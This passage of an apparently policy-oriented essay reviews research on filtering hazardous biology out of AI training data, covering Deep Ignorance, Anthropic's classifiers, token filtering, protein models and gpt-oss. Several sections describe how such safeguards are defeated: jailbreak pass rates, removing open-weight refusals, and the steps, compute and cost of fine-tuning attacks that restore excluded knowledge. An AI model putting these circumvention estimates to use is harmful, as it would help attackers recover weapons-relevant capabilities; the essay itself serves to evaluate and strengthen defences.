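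Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much a company trusts its filter, because companies rarely describe their filters. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said of the large private developers, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She pointed to hints from OpenAI, which reused GPT-4o's filters for its open-weight release. A verified exclusion claim would end this uncertainty, whether or not filtering is a good safeguard.

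### Exclusion as a minor contribution

By the first half of 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, had explained in a post on X why the company did not think filtering training data was the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. He first acknowledged the appeal of filtering, which was that Anthropic would not have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model didn't know the dangerous material.

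Filtering out only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had a relatively small effect on the abilities of Anthropic's models. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful for science. Anthropic was not sure that the reduction in risk was worth this loss. Wei also concluded that filtering "could also be brittle as models' ability to do their own research improves", because he expects models that use tools to rely less on what they learned in training. Anthropic tried filtering data of this kind too and did not find that it gave enough assurance.

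Wei prefers Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on synthetic text generated from plain-language rules about what is allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Wei likes that the company can adapt the classifiers to other threats and update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. A developer who discovers a mistake in a pretraining filter has to remove the knowledge some other way or retrain the model.

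Wei was explaining where Anthropic focuses its effort. He did not discuss safety cases or capability tests, or say that exclusion is worthless as evidence. He said the balance of benefits and drawbacks could look different for subjects with little legitimate use, and he did not rule out filtering papers on how to control AI systems. Anthropic's handling of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, shows the role of capability tests more clearly. One participant in an online discussion of Wei's post recalled that Anthropic had filtered some of that model's training data, hoping to keep it below the company's threshold for stricter protection, and that the model did not end up clearly below it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic activated the stricter protections because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background. If the participant's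 account is right, Anthropic had exclusion evidence but still had to base its decision on what the model might be able to do.

Another participant in the discussion developed the sceptical case by supposing a perfect filter, one that leaves no trace of the dangerous knowledge in the weights and does no damage elsewhere. The model could still reach the knowledge through web search, other tools and its own reasoning. To prevent that, the developer must either train the model not to use these means for harm or monitor what it does. If either works, the participant argued, the filter was unnecessary.

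The dilemma is persuasive only if the other safeguards work nearly perfectly. The first classifiers let through 4.4% of jailbreaks. Suppose, for illustration, that a filtered model has nothing useful to offer in three quarters of those cases. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about 1.1% of attempts produce dangerous help. If attackers supply the missing documents themselves, the filter contributes nothing and the share returns to 4.4%. If someone steals the weights, the classifiers are gone, but the filter still makes the thief's work harder. So filtering can be worth having alongside monitoring, though how much it helps depends heavily on which attackers the developer expects.

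Anthropic's published research is also more favourable to filtering than Wei's post. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful text about weapons from the pretraining data. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities. Some participants in the discussion wondered what had changed since, but perhaps nothing had. A cut of a third leaves most of the measured ability in place, so the researchers could reasonably call the result promising while a colleague responsible for safeguards called the effect relatively small. They may also have had different experiments in mind.

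O'Brien replied to Wei in the same discussion. He was glad that Wei had shared the company's experience but thought the community needed more evidence before changing its mind in either direction. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, whether its filter was a plain keyword list or had several stages, and whether the tests used textbook questions or longer tasks designed by experts. He also asked how much legitimate knowledge the models had lost along with the dangerous kind, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects. In his own project, adding more general biology text in place of the removed documents had repaired most of the damage to ordinary biological knowledge.

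These are fair requests, and the experiments are affordable at small scale. Another participant estimated that training a model with 6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000. The cost rises with the size of the model and the amount of text, so small experiments don't settle what filtering does to a frontier model, which is Wei's concern. Until Anthropic publishes the details, a regulator can treat his post as informed testimony from someone with unusual access, but cannot check it or tell how far it applies to another company's filter.

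O'Brien also pointed out that the debate about harm to science only makes sense for closed models like Claude, which have other safeguards. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals and run it without any classifier, so they can access any dangerous knowledge in the weights. Wei's recommendation to rely on classifiers does not work for these models. The sceptical view is therefore strongest for a closed frontier model with search tools and good monitoring, and much weaker for an open-weight model. Both O'Brien and the sceptics doubt that filtering is sufficient for open-weight models, but developers of these models have few better options.

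### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about four matters of fact:

1. **Generalization.** Can a model work out the excluded facts from the documents that remain? If a railway timetable is missing the 14:10 train but lists one at ten past every other hour, a reader will fill the gap without trying. One critic of *Deep Ignorance* argued that ordinary physics, news reports and fiction might together contain enough of the outline of a dangerous subject for a capable model to reconstruct it. The critic added that a model would do so with the same general reasoning that makes it useful. On the other side, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger.
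2. **Later fine-tuning.** How much data, computation and money does it take to restore the missing knowledge? People who rely on exclusion need the answer to be more than the expected attacker can afford. The problem is not limited to chatbots. Boyi Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, examine filtering in models trained on DNA and protein sequences, which anyone can modify if the weights are open.
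3. **Supplied documents.** How much does a filtered model help someone who already has the documents, or who lets the model search for them? If it helps about as much as an unfiltered one, exclusion protects only against people who cannot find the documents and whose model cannot find them either.
4. **The reliability of tests.** How often do capability tests miss an ability that a determined attacker could bring out? O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. If tests often miss abilities, a training record becomes more valuable as a separate source of evidence. But the belief that filtering works also comes from tests of filtered models, so unreliable tests would weaken the case for exclusion as well.

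## Whether models lack the knowledge they were never shown

A filtered model might know an excluded fact because a document or sentence stating it got past the filter, or because the model inferred it from other things it learned. A developer can catch more of these statements with a better hazard criterion, but no rule for removing statements of a fact can stop a model from inferring it.

The best way to measure a filter's effect is to train two models with the same design and the same amount of training, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. If only the filtered model does badly on the removed subject, the filter is the likely cause. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, a low score may just mean that the model is weak overall.

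### Chance-level scores in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more with a higher share of specialist and instructional material, a stage they call annealing (also known as mid-training). They stopped at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so it had some knowledge worth removing. The filtered models trained on part of their smaller dataset twice to reach the same total.

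To build the keyword list, the researchers had a language model extract terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP-Bio forget set. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. They compared two versions:

- The strong filter drops every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing.
- The weak filter works the same way in pretraining. In annealing, it passes the flagged documents to a classifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, and drops only those that the classifier also judges hazardous. It removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, and the researchers filled the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

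Models can guess many WMDP-Bio answers from the options alone, so the researchers used two stricter closed-book tests. For the robust multiple-choice test, they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. For the cloze test, which has 1,076 questions, they showed the model one answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each, adjusted for length.

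On the cloze test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored substantially worse than the unfiltered twin but better than models trained with circuit-breaking. The filtered models showed no clear loss on general knowledge or common sense. In the EleutherAI blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say this surprised them and that they now see filtering too little as a more common concern than filtering too much.

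The chance-level cloze score is good evidence that exclusion can keep biological facts out of a model's weights. The score probably overstates how well the filter works, though, because the keywords came from the documents behind the benchmark. Another experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows that the scores can also change for unexpected reasons. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with false biology and trained models on it, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents should not teach true answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

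### Anthropic's three-point drop

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch and drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so that both twins trained on the same number of examples. A small classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. On WMDP questions the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered model 30.8%, each with a margin of ±0.4. Blind guessing gets 25%, so they compared how far each model was above that:

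(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so the reported reduction is 33%. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Neither knew much about the subject, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise know most of it.

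The difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably has a lot to do with how much data the researchers were willing to remove. Chen and colleagues highlight a threshold at which no test of harmless ability dropped significantly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

Chen and colleagues also report that two classifiers scored well in testing but failed as a filter, which matters for exclusion claims. They had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on these, with an F1 of 0.96. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many harmful documents a classifier catches with how many of its flags are correct.) The small classifier came next with 0.94. But when the researchers used the two as a two-step filter, the model trained on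 the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered twin. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

The certificate described earlier includes the classifier's recall on a labelled test set. In this case, the two classifiers that did best on such a set made a filter that did nothing useful. A regulator should therefore ask for a test set of real documents, and preferably for two small models, identical except that one was trained on filtered data, showing that the same filter lowers the model's score.

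### Why a proof about whole documents may be too weak

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For document filtering, they dropped every document that a classifier judged to be medical. For token removal, they kept the documents but replaced each medical token with a placeholder, which they did not train the model to predict.

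A filtered model with a slowdown of 30 predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

These numbers can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford gave each model roughly the amount of data that makes the best use of its computation. Under that rule, computation grows with about the square of the number of weights. A document-filtered model of 1.8 billion weights therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one of 330 million. After token removal, the same model would match an unfiltered one of about 21 million weights. That is smaller than any model in their series, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the trend line beyond what they measured, and it is safer to read it as "thousands".

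Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A chance-level exam score therefore can't distinguish a 30-fold slowdown from one in the thousands. Open-ended questions separated the two kinds better. With Claude as the judge, answers from the token-filtered models scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's, and document filtering lowered the scores less. In one wrong answer, a filtered model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

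Filtering whole documents is a weaker method than filtering individual tokens, and a developer could truthfully claim to have done it while some of the targeted material stayed in the training data. A news story about a hospital strike might include two sentences on drug doses, and a classifier that scores the whole story would let them through. The developer can set a stricter threshold, but the model then loses more of the neighbouring knowledge. In 521-million-weight models, Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently removed less knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

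A certificate could in principle cover tokens instead. Under Liu and Sharma's scheme, the developer declares the training program in advance. If that program included the rule for blanking out flagged tokens, replaying a training step would also check the blanking. The classifier would still be a weak point, since the best token classifier in the medical study disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time. When the researchers deliberately added errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective.

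Rathi and Radford were partly following up an earlier surprising result. In 2019 Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained a phrase or two of French, such as a quoted saying. When prompted, the model nevertheless showed some basic French. GPT-2 had seen French in these fragments, so the result does not prove that models can learn what they were never shown, although people sometimes cite it as proof. A claim that the training data contained no French documents would have been nearly true but quite misleading.

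French is also easy to learn from fragments because the same common words and grammar recur in each one, while a specific laboratory finding may appear in only a handful of places. None of these experiments measures how many stray mentions a model needs to learn a single fact. A developer would need to know that to judge whether the few hundred documents a good classifier misses matter.

### Viral proteins

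Protein language models offer a cleaner test of inference because proteins come in separate families. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the units of a protein chain, much as text models learn to predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained them at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the database entries, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries.

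One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The score was the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. Filtering made no significant difference to the viral scores of the smaller models, but lowered them by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

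When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the 650-million-weight model got worse at predicting the sequences of those groups and stayed about the same on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models needed data from a viral family to predict its sequences well and did not readily generalize from other families. This is encouraging for exclusion, because the remaining families are similar to the missing one and training on them still did not make up for its absence.

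Other results in the same study favour the critics. The filtered model still made about a third of the unfiltered model's progress on viral mutations, although it trained on no proteins labelled as viral. Filtering also hurt it less on tests of stability (whether the protein holds together) than on tests of fitness (closer to how well the protein does its job). Stability depends largely on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn much of it from non-viral proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-weight model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so a gap remained.

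The averages also hide large differences between viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, and the unfiltered model had learned that family best. For the influenza family, the mutation scores barely changed (−0.018 over nine tests). A small gap between twins can mean that the filtered model inferred the missing knowledge, or that neither model had learned much to begin with. Each model was also trained only once, and the tests measure skill with viral proteins, which is only indirect evidence of the ability to cause harm.

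### OpenAI's negative result

Kyle O'Brien has written that his team's findings and Anthropic's are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. He was apparently referring to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous biology and had also roughly halved several biology datasets.

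The researchers compared the model whose biology training data had been cut with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about equally well on general tests and whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two performed about the same, so they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

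This contradicts the other studies less than it seems to, because halving a dataset is very different from excluding a subject. If ten documents state a fact and the developer drops each with probability one half, the chance that all ten disappear is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, so at least one almost certainly remains for the model to learn from. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens with a focus on science and code, according to its online model card, *gpt oss*, so half of the biology data may still have been a large amount.

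The two models were also developed separately and may differ in size, training and much else, and these differences could easily hide a modest effect. It is also unclear whether o4-mini's training data went through similar filters for weapons-related text, since gpt-oss reused the filters from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. If it did, the comparison measured only the effect of the halving.

Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss further on biology, since the missing half seems to have made little difference. That is reasonable for gpt-oss, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of a model whose developer had removed nearly everything on a subject. The comparison is most useful as a warning about vague claims. If a developer writes in a model card only that it "filtered" or "reduced" biology data, it could mean anything from a cut with no visible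 effect to the near-total removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What it means that filtering works better at scale

In the studies that compare several model sizes, filtering left larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the removed subjects. The medical slowdown grew with model size, and so did the loss on viral proteins. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same in language models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, where the removed subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on these subjects and stayed small on everything else.

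However, a widening gap does not mean that the filtered model knows less. Suppose, ignoring any floor on the error, that an unfiltered model's error on the removed subject falls as C^(−a), where C is training compute, and a filtered model's error falls more slowly, as C^(−b) with b < a. Rathi and Radford report that filtering does lower this exponent. The filtered model then performs like an unfiltered one trained with C^(b/a) compute, and the slowdown is C^(1 − b/a).

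Suppose b is half of a. If the developer spends 10,000 times as much computation, the slowdown grows 100-fold, so the filter looks more effective. But the filtered model now also matches an unfiltered model trained with 100 times as much computation as the one it matched before. An inability argument depends on whether the model stays below a dangerous level, and a filtered model can cross that level even as it falls further behind the unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models show this pattern on a small scale, since the filtered models got better at viral mutations as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

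A filtered model also learns more about the excluded text when the permitted text is similar to it. Roland and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 2 million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics. A model that never saw the stories about deadlines still did as well on them as an unfiltered model that had completed about 65% of its training. The other stories had evidently taught it most of what it needed. Hazardous biology presumably falls somewhere between deadline stories and Lisp, since it shares a good deal with the ordinary biology that developers want to keep.

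The trend may not continue either. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which a large enough model learns a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. The largest filtered model in any of these language studies has 6.9 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 59 times as many.

### Testing whether a model can reason its way to an excluded fact

The critic of *Deep Ignorance* thought a capable model could use reasoning to rebuild a dangerous subject from physics, news reports and fiction, but none of the twin studies tests that ability. The researchers measured how well models predict text, choose among given answers or reply to short questions. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction training, and the protein models don't process language. Of the models discussed here, only gpt-oss and o4-mini were built to reason at length, and neither comes from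 a controlled exclusion experiment.

Reasoning should help with some facts much more than others. Someone who has never read about a particular bridge can calculate whether its beams would carry a lorry, but cannot calculate the year it opened. An experiment on the generalization objection would need to keep these two kinds of fact apart, and to distinguish inference from leaks. It might go as follows:

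1. Choose a harmless subject, such as a branch of medicine. Have experts sort its facts into those that a good student could derive from neighbouring textbooks and those that nobody could, such as names and dates.
2. Add invented facts about the subject to the raw data. Nobody can derive an invented fact, so if the filtered model knows one, it must have leaked through the filter.
3. Train twins at several sizes, for example 2, 7 and 70 billion weights, with token removal for the filtered ones.
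4. Train both twins to reason at length, using problems from other subjects only.
5. Ask open questions without documents or tools, and vary how long the models may think. Ask some of the questions in plain words that avoid the vocabulary of the subject.

If the filtered model's score on derivable facts rises towards its twin's as the models grow and think for longer, exclusion can't support an inability argument for that part of the subject, however good the certificate is. If the score stays flat up to 70 billion weights, the generalization objection becomes much weaker. In either case, the filtered model should score at chance on facts that can't be derived.

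This seems affordable for a government or a large laboratory. The earlier estimate was $20,000 to train a model with 6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Computation grows roughly with weights multiplied by tokens, so a 70-billion-weight model trained on 5 trillion tokens would cost about $2.3 million, and a pair would cost less than $5 million, excluding the reasoning stage.

A cheaper test would use existing frontier models. Developers could ask a model, without a search tool, to work out findings in a harmless field that were published after its training data ended. The score would probably understate the risk, because a new discovery has left no trace in older writing, whereas an excluded fact may be decades old, and people who knew it wrote many of the remaining documents.

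## How much later fine-tuning restores

An exclusion claim describes the training history of one set of weights. The fingerprint in the certificate matches only those weights, so even one further training step produces a model it doesn't match. The certificate remains true of the original model but is not evidence about the new one. To extend the claim, whoever does the new training would have to record it as carefully as the original training and run the hazard classifier on the new documents.

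### Developers, customers and downloaders

When a developer fine-tunes its own model, for example to make a version for lawyers, extending the exclusion claim to the new version mostly takes discipline, because the recording software and the classifier are already in place. The likely failure is that the developer releases an update under the old certificate.

A developer may also let customers fine-tune a model through a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model and runs it on its own servers. Since the customer never holds the weights, the developer can check the uploads with the classifier, limit how much training each customer gets, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Customers can't get around the training limit by taking a partly restored model and continuing to train it elsewhere. The classifier will still miss some documents, as it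 does in pretraining, and customers may not want the developer to read confidential data.

With open weights, the developer has none of these controls. Other people can modify the models in any way they like, which O'Brien and colleagues call the "defining challenge" of open-weight safety. Someone has to restore the knowledge only once, because they can then publish the modified model for everyone else to download. A safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to consider the most capable person or group willing to do the work and share it, even if they intend no harm. The same applies to a closed model if someone steals its weights.

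### The fine-tuning attack in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP-Bio forget set, the collection of biology papers that had supplied the filter's keywords. Each run went through the papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. Two of the four runs adjusted all the weights, and the other two trained only a small add-on. The attacks took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips.

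This attack was long by the standards of the field. The researchers compared it with ten other studies that fine-tuned language models to elicit dual-use biology knowledge, none of which went beyond 3,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted tampering better than models with such safeguards in every test but one. The exception seems to have been an attack that altered the model's internal activations, and it worked only when the researchers tested the model with multiple-choice questions.

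They then repeated the fine-tuning with the same settings on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on the biological proxy tests did not change, whereas circuit-breaking quickly failed.

A smaller experiment supports this result. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model and its unfiltered twin on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained the filter's keywords. On the stricter version of WMDP-Bio, the filtered model rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered one from 43.6% to 45.6%. Both had become slightly better at taking tests, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

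A fine-tuning service's customers probably won't restore the missing biology by accident if they train a filtered model on contracts or support tickets. The tests used WikiText and general exam questions, though, so they don't show what happens when a customer's data is about a subject close to the missing biology.

### Did the models resist 305 million tokens, or recover after them?

Two research groups describe this attack in nearly opposite ways. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resist fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which implies that recovery takes more fine-tuning than that. Maiwald and colleagues, whose own study concerns protein models, write that recovering the performance that filtering removed takes at most 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens.

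The published results support O'Brien and colleagues, who describe their filtered models as tamper-resistant up to 10,000 steps of the attack. Before the attack, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% on the strict multiple-choice test and 36.3% on the cloze test, while the most heavily filtered model scored 35.4% and 24.4%, so full recovery would have meant regaining about 8 points on the first test and 12 on the second. After the attack, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps without seeing full recovery, so it is unknown how much further an attacker would have to go.

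Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of about $50 per run is right. It assumes that the 17 hours covered all four runs, which is consistent with figures from O'Brien and colleagues. They report that training uses 8.32 operations per weight for each token, and that each of the H100 chips they used for pretraining averaged 558 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one run of the attack would take about 8.7 hours on one chip, so four runs would take about 35 chip-hours, close to the 34 that two chips provide in 17 hours. Pretraining one of these models took 15,632 chip-hours, roughly 1,800 times as many as one run of the attack.

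O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount". They write that anyone who can manage a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to do many more. If full recovery took ten times as long as their attack, the computation would still cost only about $500. The disagreement over the word "recover" therefore matters less than it first seems, unless something other than computation limits the attacker.

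### Recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own attack, training the filtered models on the viral sequences that the filter had removed until the models recovered. This training ran for 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, which is 0.4% of the pretraining budget. They counted a filtered model as recovered on a test once it matched its unfiltered counterpart. They checked at intervals, usually of 500 steps, so each result is a range of steps.

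The table gives the computation needed in exaFLOPs, each a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations. At the prices the researchers assume, one exaFLOP costs a little over $3. The middle column is for models trained without viral proteins or their close relatives, tested on the group of viruses for which performance took longest to recover.

| Weights | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting effects of viral mutations |
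|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive case, sequence prediction with 3 billion weights, cost between $47 and $79. By this measure it took roughly a billion tokens, about three times the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used on a language model more than twice the size. The two kinds of model are too different for a strict comparison, but it is at least unsurprising that 305 million tokens left a gap.

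The recovered protein models seem to have regained the ability itself, not just a good score. After the researchers trained them further on laboratory measurements, their correlations were within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's on held-out viral tests and within 0.005 on other proteins. The attack did slight damage elsewhere, which an attacker would hardly notice. In the 650-million-weight models, prediction error on non-viral sequences rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, while the attack closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral sequences.

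In the model with 650 million weights, the group that the researchers label pathogens of concern recovered after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning, about a third of what the slowest group needed. A developer who quotes the highest figure, the compute needed to restore everything, would therefore overstate the protection against restoring the most dangerous knowledge.

The true amount of fine-tuning needed may differ from these figures. The models were trained for fewer steps than the original versions of this model family, and longer training would probably have widened the gaps and might have increased the fine-tuning needed to close them. On the other hand, the researchers tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning all the weights, and they think other attacks may require fewer resources.

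The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, and released the weights. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), cited by Maiwald and colleagues, found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some dual-use abilities. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so the share of the lost ability that fine-tuning restored can't be measured. The result does show that excluding data from a released model's training doesn't guarantee that fine-tuned versions will lack the related abilities.

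### Training on permitted data alone

In response, a fine-tuning service could screen customers' data with the same classifier that filtered the pretraining data. Every derivative would then have its own record showing that its training data had passed the filter. The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues with non-viral measurements, described earlier, shows the limits of this approach.

Training on that data, all of which the filter would have allowed, closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered model on viral proteins. Training on a mixture of viral and non-viral measurements closed 82%. On a separate set of 16 viral tests, the permitted data closed 33% of the gap and the mixture closed 51%.

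An unfiltered model with the same training stayed 0.091 ahead. That gap matters most to someone studying how filtering works, but a safety case depends on whether the filtered model reaches a dangerous level after that training. If the original unfiltered model was at that level, permitted data alone brought the filtered model between a third and two thirds of the way there.

These results are consistent with the WikiText experiment. The language models learned nothing about dangerous biology from Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects, but the protein models evidently learned something about viral proteins from measurements on bacterial or human ones. Nobody has yet published the matching test for language models, in which researchers train a filtered model on a large amount of true, permitted biology and then measure its hazardous knowledge. Until someone does, a developer should not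 assume that excluding hazardous material from the fine-tuning data preserves whatever inability the original exclusion claim supported.

### Tenfold durability, and what happens at scale

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned both kinds of model on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. For unlearning, they used RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP and which scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject.

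Rathi and Radford report that filtering is up to ten times as durable as unlearning, but that figure applies to token removal, their strictest method. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover as the unlearned model. The ratio was 3 for loss masking, which lets the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, and only 1.5 for document filtering. A developer whose exclusion claim is about whole documents therefore can't cite the tenfold figure.

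O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, yet they report an advantage of more than ten times over safeguards added after pretraining. The difference may come from how much recovery each team required. The unlearned medical model started with a far higher error than the filtered ones but lost most of it within a few steps, and only the rest of the recovery was slow. If a model becomes dangerous well before full recovery, the comparison would favour document filtering by much more than 1.5 times.

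The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models need a larger share, and they note the contradiction.

Much of the difference between the two findings may come from how the shares were calculated. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. If recovery takes twice as many tokens whenever the number of weights quadruples, the ratio of recovery tokens to pretraining tokens doubles when the pretraining data is fixed and halves when it quadruples too, so the same behaviour would produce both findings.

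A safety case needs the absolute amount of computation required for recovery, rather than a percentage, because an attacker has to supply that computation. In the protein models, this amount rose with model size, although part of the increase comes from larger networks using more computation per token. The 3-billion-weight model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-weight one, and its recovery took between 3 and 6 times as much computation, so it may not have needed any more tokens.

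Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Llama 3.1 405B has 135 times as many weights as the largest protein model. If the number of tokens stayed the same, the cost would rise from $80 to about $11,000. If the number of tokens grew with the square root of the number of weights, it would rise to about $125,000. These rough estimates extend a trend to a much larger model and from proteins to text, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Most individuals could not afford the higher figure, but a company, a university department or a state could.

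### Whether data is the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is cheap but argue that good data may be the main obstacle to a fine-tuning attack. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they infer that a suitable training set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need significant expert help. They add that dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy.

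The $200,000 is a weak guide to an attacker's costs. It paid for the datasets and a benchmark with thousands of questions that specialists wrote and checked, and it covered cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. The attack used only the biology forget set, which consists of papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Those papers already existed, and the money went mostly into judging and selecting.

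Most exclusion claims rest on filtering a crawl of the public web, so the removed documents were publicly available. The remaining protection is the difficulty of finding and recognising the right ones among hundreds of millions. That can be a real barrier for a person with little training, but it is much lower for a specialist, and it may fall as AI systems get better at searching and sorting literature.

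There is hardly any barrier to obtaining viral protein data for fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding data out of their estimates, reasoning that most of the relevant sequences are in the public domain. They caution that this may not hold for other models and kinds of data.

The argument that data is a bottleneck is strongest for knowledge that never became public, such as unpublished results or the corrections an experienced technician makes without writing them down. But a web filter doesn't remove that knowledge, because it was never in the crawl. Excluding material can make data a bottleneck only if the material is both in the developer's collection and hard for others to get, which would mostly mean licensed or private archives.

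O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that little is known about how the effort spent on a dataset affects the attack. Researchers could measure this on a harmless subject by fine-tuning the same filtered model separately on a carefully chosen set, a crude keyword selection and random samples from the field, then comparing how many tokens each needs to reach the same score. If the crude selection works nearly as well as the carefully chosen set, the data argument is much weaker.

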